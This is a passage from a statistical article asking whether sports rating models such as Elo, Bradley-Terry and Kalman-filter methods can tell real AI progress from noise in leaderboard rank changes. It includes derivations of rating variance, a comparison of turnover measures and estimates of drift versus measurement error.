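# Can turnover models from sports rankings tell real AI progress from noise in leaderboard changes?

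## Ratings, rankings and the reasons a rank can change

Public leaderboards rank AI models by their scores on a set of test tasks or by how often people prefer their answers. The order changes almost every week. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on Arena, the best-known leaderboard based on votes, according to the Chinese weekly digest *AI大模型周榜* (凤凰网, 2026). In the digest's 23 November edition, it ranked eighth. A reader who chose the model in September will want to know whether the drop reflects a real change or only noise in the rankings.

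Sport has faced the problem of telling real change from noise in rankings for much longer than AI has. Chess players and national football teams constantly move up and down official rankings, and researchers have found that simple random models reproduce much of this movement. No published study seems to have fitted one of these models to an AI leaderboard. Whether doing so would help depends on what a rank is and what can change it.

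### Ratings, ranks and standard errors

A rating is a number that estimates how strong a competitor is, and a rank is the competitor's place when the ratings are sorted from high to low. Ranks don't show how far apart the ratings are. Two neighbours on the list are one place apart whether their ratings differ by 2 points or 50. A tiny drop in rating can therefore move a model down several places if many others have similar ratings, while a large drop may not change its rank if few do.

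Every rating also has some error, because it is based on a finite number of matches, votes or test questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that endless measurement would give. If a model solves 70 percent of a 500-task test, the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Leaderboards tend to show a confidence interval instead, which commonly extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. More votes make this interval narrower. In one edition of a table on Arena, a model with 67,755 votes has a rating of 1515 ± 4, while a model with 3,564 votes has a rating of 1505 ± 12.

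Arena converts these intervals into a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. The model at 1515 ranked ninth, with a spread from 4 to 16. This method is cautious because it allows for chance to favor every rival at once, but it does suggest that a drop of three or four places means little in that part of the table.

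### Two kinds of AI leaderboard

On a leaderboard with a fixed task set, every model attempts the same problems, and its score is the share it solves or an average over several such tests. The score changes only if someone re-runs the model or changes the test.

Arena compares models by pairwise votes. It began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and announced its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count. The results measure the preferences of the people who visit, on the prompts they choose.

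Rankings from human votes and rankings from standardized tests can disagree. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) compares the two for the first week of November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on both, but OpenAI's models did better in standardized tests than in human votes. A model can also lose ground on one measure without losing ground on the other.

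### Elo and Bradley-Terry

Turning wins and losses into ratings takes a model of how strength produces results. A familiar one is the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after each game:

r′ = r + K(S − E), with E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here r is the rating before the game and r′ the rating after it. S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the expected result given that difference. The constant K sets how far one game can move a rating. A player who leads by 100 points has an E of 0.64. With K at 32, that player gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat. A lead of 2 points gives an E of 0.503, and the two players would need around 120,000 games for an edge that small to be two standard errors above 0.5.

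The constants are conventions. *Statistical Properties of Rankings in Sports and Games* (Morales, Flores and colleagues, 2021) describes how FIFA, the world football federation, uses 600 where chess uses 400 and varies K from 5 to 60 with the importance of the match. With FIFA's 600, a 100-point lead gives an expected result of 59 percent.

Arena started with Elo and, in December 2023, moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ and sets

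P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The Bradley-Terry model uses a curve of the same shape as Elo's but fits the ratings differently. Elo updates ratings after each game, so recent results weigh most. Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once, regardless of their order, to find the strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Giving less weight to old results is useful for an athlete in training, but if a model never changes, its old votes are as informative as new ones and discarding them only adds noise.

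*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's version. Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model. Since only differences between strengths affect the probabilities, the zero point is arbitrary. Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and shifts them all so that one reference model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, has a score of 1,114. A score of 1,505 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores, and votes between two models can slightly change the rating of a third.

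*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for the method: the sample of comparisons must be unbiased, strength must be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and a chain of matchups must connect every model to every other. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research that found Bradley-Terry accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and Elo highly dependent on its settings. The researchers preferred Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. Arena has partly addressed the problem of uneven comparisons since July 2025 by giving less weight to battles of a kind that appears often, which also widens the intervals, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

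### Three measures of churn

Rank churn is any change in who holds which place between two editions of a ranking. Researchers who study it across many sports need measures that don't depend on how each sport awards points. An invented three-place list, in which five competitors appear over four editions, shows how the common measures work.

| Place | Edition 1 | Edition 2 | Edition 3 | Edition 4 |
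| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A | A | E |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | B | C | B |

Turnover is the number of distinct competitors that have appeared in the list up to a given date, divided by the length of the list. It can never fall, because competitors that drop out still count. *Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure to compare 30 rankings, from universities to words. In the invented list, turnover is 3/3 for the first two editions, 4/3 when D appears and 5/3 when E appears.

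Flux, from the same work, is the average probability that a competitor enters or leaves the list between two editions. Nobody leaves after edition 1, one of three leaves after edition 2 (B), and two of three leave after edition 3 (C and D), so the flux is 1/3. B's return in edition 4 counts toward flux but not turnover, because turnover includes each name only once.

Morales and colleagues define the rank diversity of a place as the number of different competitors who held it, divided by the number of editions. First place had two holders in four editions, so its diversity is 0.5. Second place had four, which gives the maximum of 1. A place with the same holder throughout would have the minimum, 0.25. The text of their paper reverses the two extremes, but its worked example follows the formula. The swap between B and C after edition 1 does not affect turnover or flux.

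All three measures use only names and places. Nothing in them records why a name moved.

### Five causes

Skill drift is a real change in a single competitor's strength over time. Athletes improve with training and decline with age or injury, and most people think of this when they see a player drop in the rankings.

Measurement error is the part of a score that would differ if somebody measured an unchanged competitor again. In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without telling the organisers they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Both scores had intervals of roughly 20 points either way, far wider than those of today's leading models, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to the top of the current table.

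A model can also fall in rank because a stronger competitor enters. In edition 4 of the invented list, A drops to second place because E arrived, though A may be exactly as good as before. Removing competitors can have the opposite effect. If the organisers withdrew C and D before edition 4, B returned to the list without improving. Removals are common on Arena. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models that had all but stopped appearing in battles without any notice, compared with 47 on the official list of retirements. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model may be retired if it is no longer accessible, if its series has a newer member, or if several providers offer cheaper and strictly better models.

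Finally, the organisers can change the rules or the test. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published a second ranking that controlled for answer length and for formatting such as headers, bold type and lists. It used the same votes but put the same models in a different order. Another leaderboard, Design Arena, reported an "oversight" in its Elo system in October 2025 and switched to Bradley-Terry. The test also changes if visitors start to bring harder prompts, even when the rules stay the same.

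### Athletes change, released models mostly don't

These causes don't matter equally in sport and in AI, which is the main weakness of the analogy. A tennis player ranked second in spring and eighth in autumn may well be playing worse. A decline in ability can rarely explain a similar fall for a released AI model, because its ability depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and these normally stay fixed after release. The remaining explanations are error, new entrants, removals and rule changes.

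The exceptions are mostly models that run on the developer's own servers. OpenAI's GPT-4 service switched automatically from its March version to its June version on 27 June 2023, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). In March 2025 the software developer Simon Willison called the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" risky to build on because the model behind it tended to change without warning. Using dated version names avoids most of this problem.

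When models' weights are fixed, progress has to come mostly from new models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks that model 37th of 240, down from 2nd of 155 at its release in February 2026. The model could have dropped this far without getting any worse.

"Capability change" therefore has two easily confused meanings: one system gets better, or the best available system gets better. In athletics the two overlap, since a runner who improves may also break the world record. In AI they are almost entirely separate, because new models can advance the frontier while every model already on the list stays the same. The frontier can also stall while newcomers keep changing the rankings below it. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI. A company worried that the model in its product has degraded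 needs the first meaning, while somebody trying to judge the pace of the field needs the second.

### Null models

Separating a real change from noise requires a null model, which describes what the data would look like if a stated effect were absent. Under the constant-skill null, no competitor's skill changes and all movement comes from chance results. Suppose an AI model's score drops from 1505 to 1485 and each score has a standard error of 2. If the two scores come from separate votes, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The 20-point drop is about seven times that, so chance alone is not a credible explanation.

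Rejecting the null rules out chance results as the only cause of a drop in rank, but every other cause remains possible, so the model did not necessarily get worse. LMSYS faced a similar problem when the retired March version of GPT-4 had a higher rating than its June successor. The group listed three possible reasons: the users or their prompts might have changed around July, the March version had never faced the models added after July, or people really did prefer it. The ratings alone could not distinguish between these explanations, so LMSYS put the old version back online and collected 1,000 new votes. It still did well against the other models, which counts against the first two explanations, though 1,000 votes is not many.

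The null hypothesis also has to match the question. If the question is whether the best available system is improving, the relevant null is that newcomers are no better on average than their predecessors, and occasional new top scores result only from more attempts. Leaderboard data could decisively reject this null even if they fail to reject constant skill for every incumbent.

Failing to reject a null hypothesis proves little by itself. With the same standard error of 2.8, a drop of 2 points is consistent with no change in the model and nearly as consistent with a true loss of 5 points.

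## How much a rating ladder moves when no one's skill changes

Using the constant-skill null requires knowing how much churn it predicts, which depends on how a ranking calculates its ratings. If every player's skill is fixed, an Elo ladder, which updates ratings after every game, keeps reshuffling indefinitely, while a leaderboard that refits its ratings to all the votes so far moves less and less as votes accumulate.

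### What mathematicians have proved about Elo

Suppose a fixed pool of players has true strengths that never change. Each game pairs two of them at random, and the odds of each result depend only on the difference between their strengths. Elo then moves points from one player to the other. The new ratings depend only on the old ratings and the latest result, so the ratings form a Markov chain.

Every game moves some points, so individual ratings can't settle, but their distribution can. A stationary distribution is a spread of possible ratings that stays the same from one game to the next. Cortez and Tossounian (2026), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, credit David Aldous with the 2017 proof that Elo has exactly one. They add that the ladder approaches it exponentially fast, and that for small K the average distance between a player's rating and true strength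 is at most a constant times √K. Cutting K to a quarter therefore roughly halves the error. In their simulations of two players, the error closely followed the √K curve when K was small.

They also proved that the stationary distribution covers every set of ratings with the right total, so every possible order of the players keeps coming back, including the one with the weakest player on top. If the players differ a lot in strength, that order may take a very long time to appear.

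The ratings are also slightly biased. When Cortez and Tossounian simulated two players with a deliberately large K, the stronger player's average rating was too high and the weaker player's too low. The predicted scores are still right on average, but the ratings have to overshoot slightly to make them so, because the expected-score curve flattens as the gap between two players grows.

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, studied a version of Elo that caps ratings and lets some pairs meet more often than others. They showed that a player's rating, averaged over enough games, is very likely to be close to their true rating. The upper limits they derived for the variance and the squared bias are both proportional to K, and both grow if the schedule splits players into groups that rarely meet.

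### When results go in circles

These proofs about true strengths assume that one number per player is enough to predict results. That assumption fails in games where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that such games still have exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, provided the schedule connects all the players, but those ratings depend on who plays whom.

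A change in who plays whom can move a player from first to last even when no one's skill changes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 75 percent of their games, which corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points. If all three pairs meet equally often, all three ratings settle at the same value. If A and C never meet, A ends up 191 points above B, and B 191 above C. If instead A and B never meet, B ends up 191 points above C, and C 191 above A.

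Hamilton and colleagues could not show that the ratings have a stationary distribution, even when results are transitive. Aldous's proof seems to establish that they do. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) says this proof does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. If so, the ratings would still move perpetually when results are intransitive, but around a different point.

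Real results depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena battles between 129 AI models, and rejected it for all eight. The departure may be small for Arena. Their standard version of the test did not reject Bradley-Terry there, so they used a different one, and so many votes can make even a slight misfit detectable. Estimating a separate win rate for every pair of AI models predicted Arena votes slightly less well than Elo did.

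The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when the players have a consistent order but their win rates don't follow its curve. Tang and colleagues showed that Elo can then rank players in the wrong order if matchmaking is uneven, even with unlimited games and a vanishingly small K. For a real ladder, a null model that assumes constant skill therefore has to hold the schedule constant too.

### How far the ratings wander

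We can calculate the size of the movement if we assume that all players are equally strong, opponents are random, there are no draws and the pool is large. We measure each rating from the pool's average, so everyone's true value is 0. Let X be a player's rating and Y the opponent's, each with variance V. X and Y are nearly uncorrelated because the pool is large.

The chess formula for the expected result can be written with the natural exponential if s = 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. For rating gaps that are small compared with 400, it is close to a straight line:

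E ≈ 1/2 + (X − Y)/(4s)

The players are equally strong, so the actual result S is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Write it as 1/2 + ε, where ε is +1/2 or −1/2 and has a variance of 1/4. The Elo update becomes

X′ = X + K[ε − (X − Y)/(4s)]

Now square both sides and take the average. The noise ε is independent of the ratings, which leaves

average of X′² ≈ V − KV/(2s) + K²/4 + K²V/(8s²)

The second term is the pull back toward the true value. An overrated player has an expected result above 1/2 but wins only half the games, so the player loses points on average. The third term is the noise that each new result adds. The last term is only K/(4s) times as large as the pull, which is under 5 percent at K = 32, so it can be dropped.

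In the stationary distribution the variance is the same before and after the game, so the pull and the noise must cancel:

KV/(2s) = K²/4, and therefore V = sK/2 ≈ 86.9K

At K = 32 the variance is about 2,780 and the standard deviation is about 53 points. At K = 4 the standard deviation is about 19 points. These errors remain no matter how many games are played.

Szczecinski (2026) gives the same formula in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* and credits it to a 2024 analysis by Gomes de Pinho Zanco and colleagues. He checked it by simulating 30 players of unequal strength. With K averaging 20, the formula predicts a variance of 1,740, and the simulation gave about 1,762. With K at 60, the predicted variance was 5,220 and the simulated variance was about 5,807. The dropped term grows with K and explains part of that larger gap.

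The formula works for unequal players because a lopsided match has a more predictable result, which adds less noise, but also a weaker pull back toward the players' true ratings, and the two effects roughly cancel. Draws reduce the noise without changing the pull. If half the games between equal players were draws, the standard deviation at K = 32 would fall from 53 points to 37.

The gap between two players' ratings includes both players' errors, so its variance is 2V, or sK. At K = 32, two equally skilled players will typically be about 75 points apart. If one of them is truly 50 points stronger, the ladder will still rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, assuming the errors are roughly normal and independent.

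Szczecinski suggests as a rule of thumb that two players' ratings should differ by at least √(sK) before we confidently call one better. A gap of that size corresponds to a probability of about 84 percent that the higher-rated player is better. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a K of 10 for players who have ever reached 2400, so their threshold is about 42 points. In March 2026, each player in FIDE's top 20 was less than 20 points from the next.

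### How fast they wander

The same update equation gives the speed. Suppose a player's rating is too high by δ points and the opponents' ratings are right on average. The expected change in one game is −Kδ/(4s), so each game removes a fraction K/(4s) of the error on average. After n games the expected error is

δ(1 − K/(4s))ⁿ ≈ δe^(−nK/(4s))

The relaxation time is the number of games it takes for the expected error to shrink to 1/e, or 37 percent, of its original size. It equals 4s/K, or about 695/K games per player, which again agrees with Szczecinski. Robbins's *Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model* gives FIDE's values of K as 40 for new players, 20 after 30 games and 10 for the strongest players. The values used below are these three plus 32 and 4.

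| K | Standard deviation (points) | Relaxation time (games per player) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 19 | 174 |
| 10 | 29 | 69 |
| 20 | 42 | 35 |
| 32 | 53 | 22 |
| 40 | 59 | 17 |

No choice of K makes a ladder both quick to adjust and steady. Robbins simulated a large pool with fixed skills, spread around 1500 with a standard deviation of 200, over 250 rounds. At K = 40 the ratings approached the true skills quickly, but the correlation between the two settled just below 0.95. At K = 10 the correlation passed 0.98, although the errors were still shrinking when the simulation ended. The variance formula fits these results reasonably well, predicting long-run correlations of about 0.96 for K = 40 and 0.99 for K = 10.

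Many real ladders never reach the stationary distribution. In another of Robbins's simulations, 30 teams started with equal ratings and played 17 games each, as in a season of American football. With K at 20, the ratings were still off by more than 100 points on average at the end. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams and found that the vast majority of ratings had not converged. A team in such a ranking may climb for years because its starting rating was too low, without any change in skill.

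Once the ladder has converged, equally strong players keep changing places indefinitely, with no overall trend. If there are 100 such players, then by symmetry each spends a tenth of the time in the top ten. All 100 eventually appear there, so turnover rises to its maximum of 10. At K = 32, a player's current rating has a correlation of only about 0.05 with their rating 65 games later. A lower K makes rating changes smaller, but it doesn't make the order of equal players more stable in the long run. At K = 4, the same reshuffling takes eight times as many games.

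All of this assumes a fixed pool and a constant K. Ratings move more when newcomers start at an arbitrary rating or when K varies with the importance of the match.

### A leaderboard refitted to all its votes

An Elo ladder stays noisy because each new game reduces the weight of earlier results. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to n games between equal players in a large pool gives a rating with a variance of about 4s²/n. Setting this equal to the Elo rating's variance, sK/2, gives n = 8s/K. At K = 32, an Elo rating is about as precise as a Bradley-Terry rating based on 43 games, even if the player has played thousands. Ratings on a leaderboard such as Arena, which fits the Bradley-Terry model to its accumulated votes, can keep getting more precise as votes are added.

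The calculation below shows how much a ladder's ratings should move between editions if no model changes. It is original, though it rests on standard properties of statistical estimates.

Start with the simplest case, in which a rating is just an average of n₁ votes, each with variance σ². The variance of this first rating, R₁, is V₁ = σ²/n₁. The next edition adds m votes, for a total of n₂, and the new rating is

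R₂ = (n₁/n₂)R₁ + (m/n₂)Y

where Y is the average of the new votes alone. Since Y is independent of R₁, the two ratings are related only through the first term:

Cov(R₁, R₂) = (n₁/n₂)(σ²/n₁) = σ²/n₂ = V₂

The covariance of the two editions equals the variance of the later one. The variance of the revision is therefore

Var(R₂ − R₁) = V₁ + V₂ − 2V₂ = V₁ − V₂

With a third edition, the same argument shows that R₃ has a covariance of V₃ with both earlier ratings. The covariance of two successive revisions is then

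Cov(R₂ − R₁, R₃ − R₂) = V₃ − V₂ − V₃ + V₂ = 0

A model that rose in the last edition is no more likely to fall in the next than to rise again. But on an Elo ladder, or on a leaderboard that retests every model for each edition, a model that rises in one edition tends to fall in the next.

Bradley-Terry ratings aren't simple averages, but the result also holds for them if they are efficient, meaning that no other unbiased estimate from the same votes has a smaller variance. They are close to efficient when there are many votes and the model is right.

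If R₂ were correlated with the difference R₁ − R₂, adding a small multiple of that difference to R₂, with the sign opposite to the correlation, would give an unbiased estimate with a smaller variance than R₂. That is impossible if R₂ is efficient, so the correlation must be zero. The earlier rating is therefore the later one plus an uncorrelated error, and V₁ = V₂ + Var(R₁ − R₂), as before. Since R₃ is also efficient, its covariance with each earlier rating is again V₃, and successive revisions are again uncorrelated.

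A model with a 95 percent interval of ±5 points has a standard error of 5/1.96, or 2.55 points, and a variance V₁ of 6.5. If the next edition keeps the old votes and adds 10 percent more, the variance V₂ is 6.5/1.1, or 5.9. The variance of the revision is V₁ − V₂, or about 0.6, so a typical revision is about 0.8 points. If the organisers instead threw away the old votes and collected the same number again, the typical change would be √2 × 2.55, or 3.6 points.

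An Elo-type null would predict far more movement still. On a busy leaderboard, a model can collect thousands of votes between two editions, many times the relaxation time of 174 games at K = 4. Its Elo ratings in the two editions would be almost independent and would typically differ by √2 × 19, or about 26 points. Anyone using this null for a refitted leaderboard could mistake a real 10-point shift for noise.

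If a model's rating starts with a variance of V₁, its successive revisions have variances of V₁ − V₂, V₂ − V₃ and so on, which add up to no more than V₁ however many editions follow. The rating of the model in the example should end up about 2.55 points from its present value, even after unlimited votes. Two models half a point apart may still swap places several times, but the order of any two models with different true strengths eventually stops changing.

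These formulas hold only if the organisers keep all the old votes and treat them the same way in every edition. They still hold roughly if the votes are weighted, provided the weights stay constant, because a weighted average of independent votes behaves much like a plain one. New weights, deleted votes or a different mix of prompts can shift the ratings by more than V₁ − V₂ implies. In the example, a 5-point revision would be more than six times the typical size.

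## Why the amount of turnover cannot tell skill change from measurement error

Athletes improve and decline, so movement in a sports ranking reflects both changes in skill and chance. A standard statistical model of this mixture shows why we can't determine how much each contributes from the number of moves between two editions.

Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, describes the simplest version. A competitor's true level μ takes a random step between editions, and each published score y adds a new error to that level:

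yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ

The steps η are skill drift, with variance σ²η, and the errors ε are measurement error, with variance σ²ε. All of them average zero and are independent. If σ²η is zero, the competitor's skill never changes and the scores scatter around a fixed level. If σ²ε is zero, every change in the score is a real change in skill.

The score changes by ηₜ + εₜ₊₁ − εₜ from one edition to the next. This change has a variance of σ²η + 2σ²ε, in which the error variance counts twice because each score contains its own error.

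### Two pools with the same churn

Suppose one competitor's skill drifts with σ²η = 2 and is measured without error, while another's skill never changes but is measured with an error variance of 1. For both, the change in score between editions has a variance of 2, so both scores typically move by about 1.4 points.

Turnover also depends on how far apart the competitors are, but an original calculation shows that this doesn't help separate skill change from measurement error. In one pool, true skills are constant and normally distributed with a variance of 100, and each edition adds errors with a variance of 1. The published scores then have a variance of 101, and a competitor's scores in two successive editions have a covariance of 100.

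A second pool has no measurement error, and its true skills have a variance of 101. Between editions, each competitor's skill moves about 1 percent of the way back to the average and then takes a random step with a variance of 1.99. The scores again have a variance of 101 and a covariance of 100 from one edition to the next. Means, variances and covariances determine a normal distribution, so any two successive editions have the same joint distribution in both pools. The expected number of swaps and the flux of a top ten are therefore also the same.

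Total turnover over many editions is also ambiguous, because it depends on how close the competitors are in skill. In the Elo example with 100 equally strong players, everyone eventually reached the top ten even though no one's skill changed.

Measurement error can strongly affect which schools make an official list. Kane and Staiger (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, describe how North Carolina honored the 25 schools with the largest test gains each year. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7 percent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools made the list at least once, and the smallest schools were 23 times as likely to do so as the largest. Small schools also dominated the list of schools that needed help, because an average over fewer students varies more and is therefore more likely to be very high or very low.

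### Errors reverse and drift accumulates

A third edition makes it possible to separate the two. A lucky score raises the change into its edition and lowers the change out of it by the same amount, while a real improvement stays. Successive changes therefore share one error with opposite signs, which gives them a covariance of −σ²ε. Koopman divides this by the variance of a change to get the correlation:

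ρ = −σ²ε / (σ²η + 2σ²ε) = −1 / (q + 2), where q = σ²η / σ²ε

If error causes all the changes, q is 0 and the correlation between consecutive changes is −0.5. As drift grows relative to error, q rises and this correlation approaches 0. Changes two or more editions apart share no error, so their correlation is 0 whatever the value of q.

In the model, the change across k editions has variance kσ²η + 2σ²ε, because the steps add up but only the first and last errors affect the change. This formula and the sample sizes below are original calculations from the model.

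| | Pure error (σ²ε = 1) | Mixture (σ²η = 1, σ²ε = 0.5) | Pure drift (σ²η = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of change over 1 edition | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Over 2 editions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Over 5 editions | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Over 10 editions | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Correlation of successive changes | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

The same idea works with only the names on each list. If all the movement is error, a top ten will have lost about as many of its original members after ten editions as after one. If skill drifts, it will have lost more after ten.

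### How many editions the test needs

If the true correlation is 0, an estimate from n successive changes has a standard error of about 1/√n. A value of −0.5 is therefore two standard errors from 0 when n is 16, which takes 17 editions. With that many editions, if a competitor's score moves only through error, the estimate has an even chance of being more than two standard errors from 0. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 27 changes.

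A small amount of drift is much harder to detect. If drift accounts for 20 percent of the variance of the changes, q is 0.5 and the correlation is −0.4. Distinguishing −0.4 from −0.5 at two standard errors takes about 200 changes, or nearly four years of weekly editions.

Data on many competitors over a few editions can substitute for data on one competitor over many editions. Kane and Staiger found a correlation of −0.37 between successive yearly changes in North Carolina schools' fourth-grade math scores. Doubling the size of this correlation gives the transitory share of the variance in those changes, 74 percent. For the progress individual students made during fourth grade, the correlation was −0.45 and the transitory share 90 percent. Their plots for 1998 cover 1,163 schools. If each school contributed one pair of changes, the standard error of the correlation would be only about 0.03.

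"Transitory" covers more than the luck of which students a school gets. Kane and Staiger's examples include a disruptive student and a dog barking in the parking lot on test day. A disruptive student may really reduce what the class learns that year. The reversal test separates lasting changes from temporary ones, so it cannot tell a real but temporary change from measurement error.

### How sports ratings separate the two

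The best way to rate a competitor depends on how much of the movement is drift. The Kalman filter, which Koopman derives for the local level model, keeps an estimate of the true level and a variance p that measures the uncertainty. When a new score arrives, the filter moves the estimate toward it by a fraction

k = p / (p + σ²ε)

The uncertainty then falls to kσ²ε, and the filter adds σ²η before the next edition because the level may have moved.

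Pure drift, pure error and the mixture in the table all have a one-step variance of 2, but the right ratings are quite different. With pure drift, k is always 1, so only the latest score matters. With pure error and no prior knowledge, k is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, so the estimate is the plain average of all scores so far. For the mixture, k settles at about 0.73, so the latest score gets 73 percent of the weight, the one before it 20 percent and the one before that 5 percent.

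Glickman brought this approach to chess in the mid-1990s with his Glicko system. He explains in *Glicko-Boost* that each player has a rating and a "ratings deviation" that measures its uncertainty. Results typically move uncertain ratings more than well-established ones. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021) show in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* that Glicko, Elo and TrueSkill, a system for online games, are all close to simplified Kalman filters. If a player stops competing, the usual version keeps the rating fixed and increases its variance over time.

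Elo corresponds to giving every player the same constant variance. Szczecinski and Tihon interpret K as that variance in suitable units, which explains why some ladders lower K for players who have completed many games. K therefore includes an assumption about drift. Suppose true strength takes a random step with variance Q between games. Adding this to the earlier calculation for equally strong players without draws gives a rating error with a variance of

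V = sK/2 + 2sQ/K

The first term is noise from results, and the second is the error from the rating lagging behind changes in skill. Their sum is smallest when K = 2√Q, which is twice the typical change in skill between games. FIDE's K of 10 for its strongest players would be the best choice if their true strength moved by about 5 points between games. For a competitor whose skill never changes, the best K shrinks toward zero as games accumulate.

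The size of the drift can also be estimated from match results. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) treats skill as a hidden state that changes over time and match results as noisy observations of it. In this framework, filtering estimates current skill from the results so far, smoothing estimates past skill using later results as well, and parameter estimation finds constants such as the drift rate τ. A τ of zero gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

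Win-loss data make it easier to separate skill change from noise because the model doesn't have to estimate the amount of noise separately. The Bradley-Terry curve determines how random a match should be from the two players' strengths. To estimate τ, Duffield and colleagues start with a guess, use it to smooth every player's history, and calculate a new τ from the average squared change in skill per unit of time. They then repeat the process with the new value.

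Good forecasts are weak evidence that a model has separated drift from noise correctly, since a well-tuned Elo can predict tennis about as well without estimating either. Several models were fitted to women's tennis from 2019 to 2021 and tested on matches from 2022. Elo and Glicko both had an average log loss of 0.636, compared with 0.693 for giving each player a 50% chance in every match. The best state-space model scored 0.635. Another, based on TrueSkill, used an approximation that led it to miss the best parameter values, and it scored 0.668. In football and chess, the state-space models did somewhat better than Elo.

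Smoothing is more useful than filtering for judging whether an old change was real. With trial parameters, Argentina's filtered rating dropped sharply after its loss to Saudi Arabia at the 2022 World Cup, which Argentina went on to win. The smoothed rating changed much less because it used the later wins as well as the surprising defeat and the matches before it, while the filtered rating used no later results.

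All these estimates depend on a correct model of the noise. If match results are more erratic than the curve predicts, the estimated drift may include some of the extra noise. Draws are one complication in modeling the noise. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) presents a system in which the chance of a draw can depend on the players' strengths, and applies it to correspondence chess.

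### Drift and error in four American leagues

*How often does the best team win* (2017) fits a state-space model to betting odds for about 55,500 games played between 2006 and 2016 in the major North American leagues for baseball (MLB), hockey (NHL), basketball (NBA) and American football (NFL). Odds contain more information than results because they show how likely each team was to win. The model treats the log-odds of a home win as the sum of the difference in team strength, the home advantage and a game-level error. It lets team strength change from week to week and between seasons.

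The table gives the estimated standard deviations in log-odds. In an even game, an increase of 0.1 in log-odds raises the probability of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. The last two columns are this report's own calculations for a team that plays one game a week, assuming the opponents' strength and the home advantage are known.

| League | Game-level error | Weekly drift | Typical change between two weekly games | Share of variance from drift |
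| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLB | 0.201 | 0.027 | 0.29 | 0.9% |
| NHL | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 11% |
| NBA | 0.274 | 0.166 | 0.42 | 16% |
| NFL | 0.233 | 0.147 | 0.36 | 17% |

Baseball and American football have changes of similar size, but drift's share of them is about 19 times as large in football. Over a whole season, drift accumulates to about a fifth of the variance in baseball and more than 70 percent in football.

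Baseball's game-level error probably includes real differences in strength. Teams rotate their starting pitchers, so a team can be stronger on Tuesday than on Wednesday without any lasting change. The error column also leaves out most of the luck in the games, because the data are odds.

Team strength also moves back toward the league average between seasons, by 31 percent in the NFL and 46 percent in the NHL. The draft, which tends to give the worst teams the first choice of new players, may be one reason. This reversion can look like measurement error in the reversal test. If true strength keeps a fraction φ of its distance from the average, successive changes have a correlation of −(1 − φ)/2 even when measurement is perfect. With the NHL's φ of 0.54, the correlation is −0.23, and anyone using the test would wrongly attribute 46 percent of the variance to error.

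Comparing editions that are further apart can separate reversion from error. Error lowers the correlation between any two editions by the same amount, while reversion lowers it further as the gap grows. Kane and Staiger found a correlation of 0.77 between school math scores one year apart, and each additional year reduced it by about 10 percent. Steady reversion alone would have given 0.9 after one year, so they attributed the difference, 13 percent of the variance between schools, to temporary factors. These factors accounted for 74 percent of the variance in yearly changes, so a ranking that is fairly reliable about who is better can still be very unreliable about who has improved.

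### What changes for AI models

A released AI model with fixed weights should have no skill drift, so its q is 0. If a leaderboard measured the model again with new votes for each edition, successive changes in its score should have a correlation of −0.5, and the variance of the change should not grow with the gap between editions.

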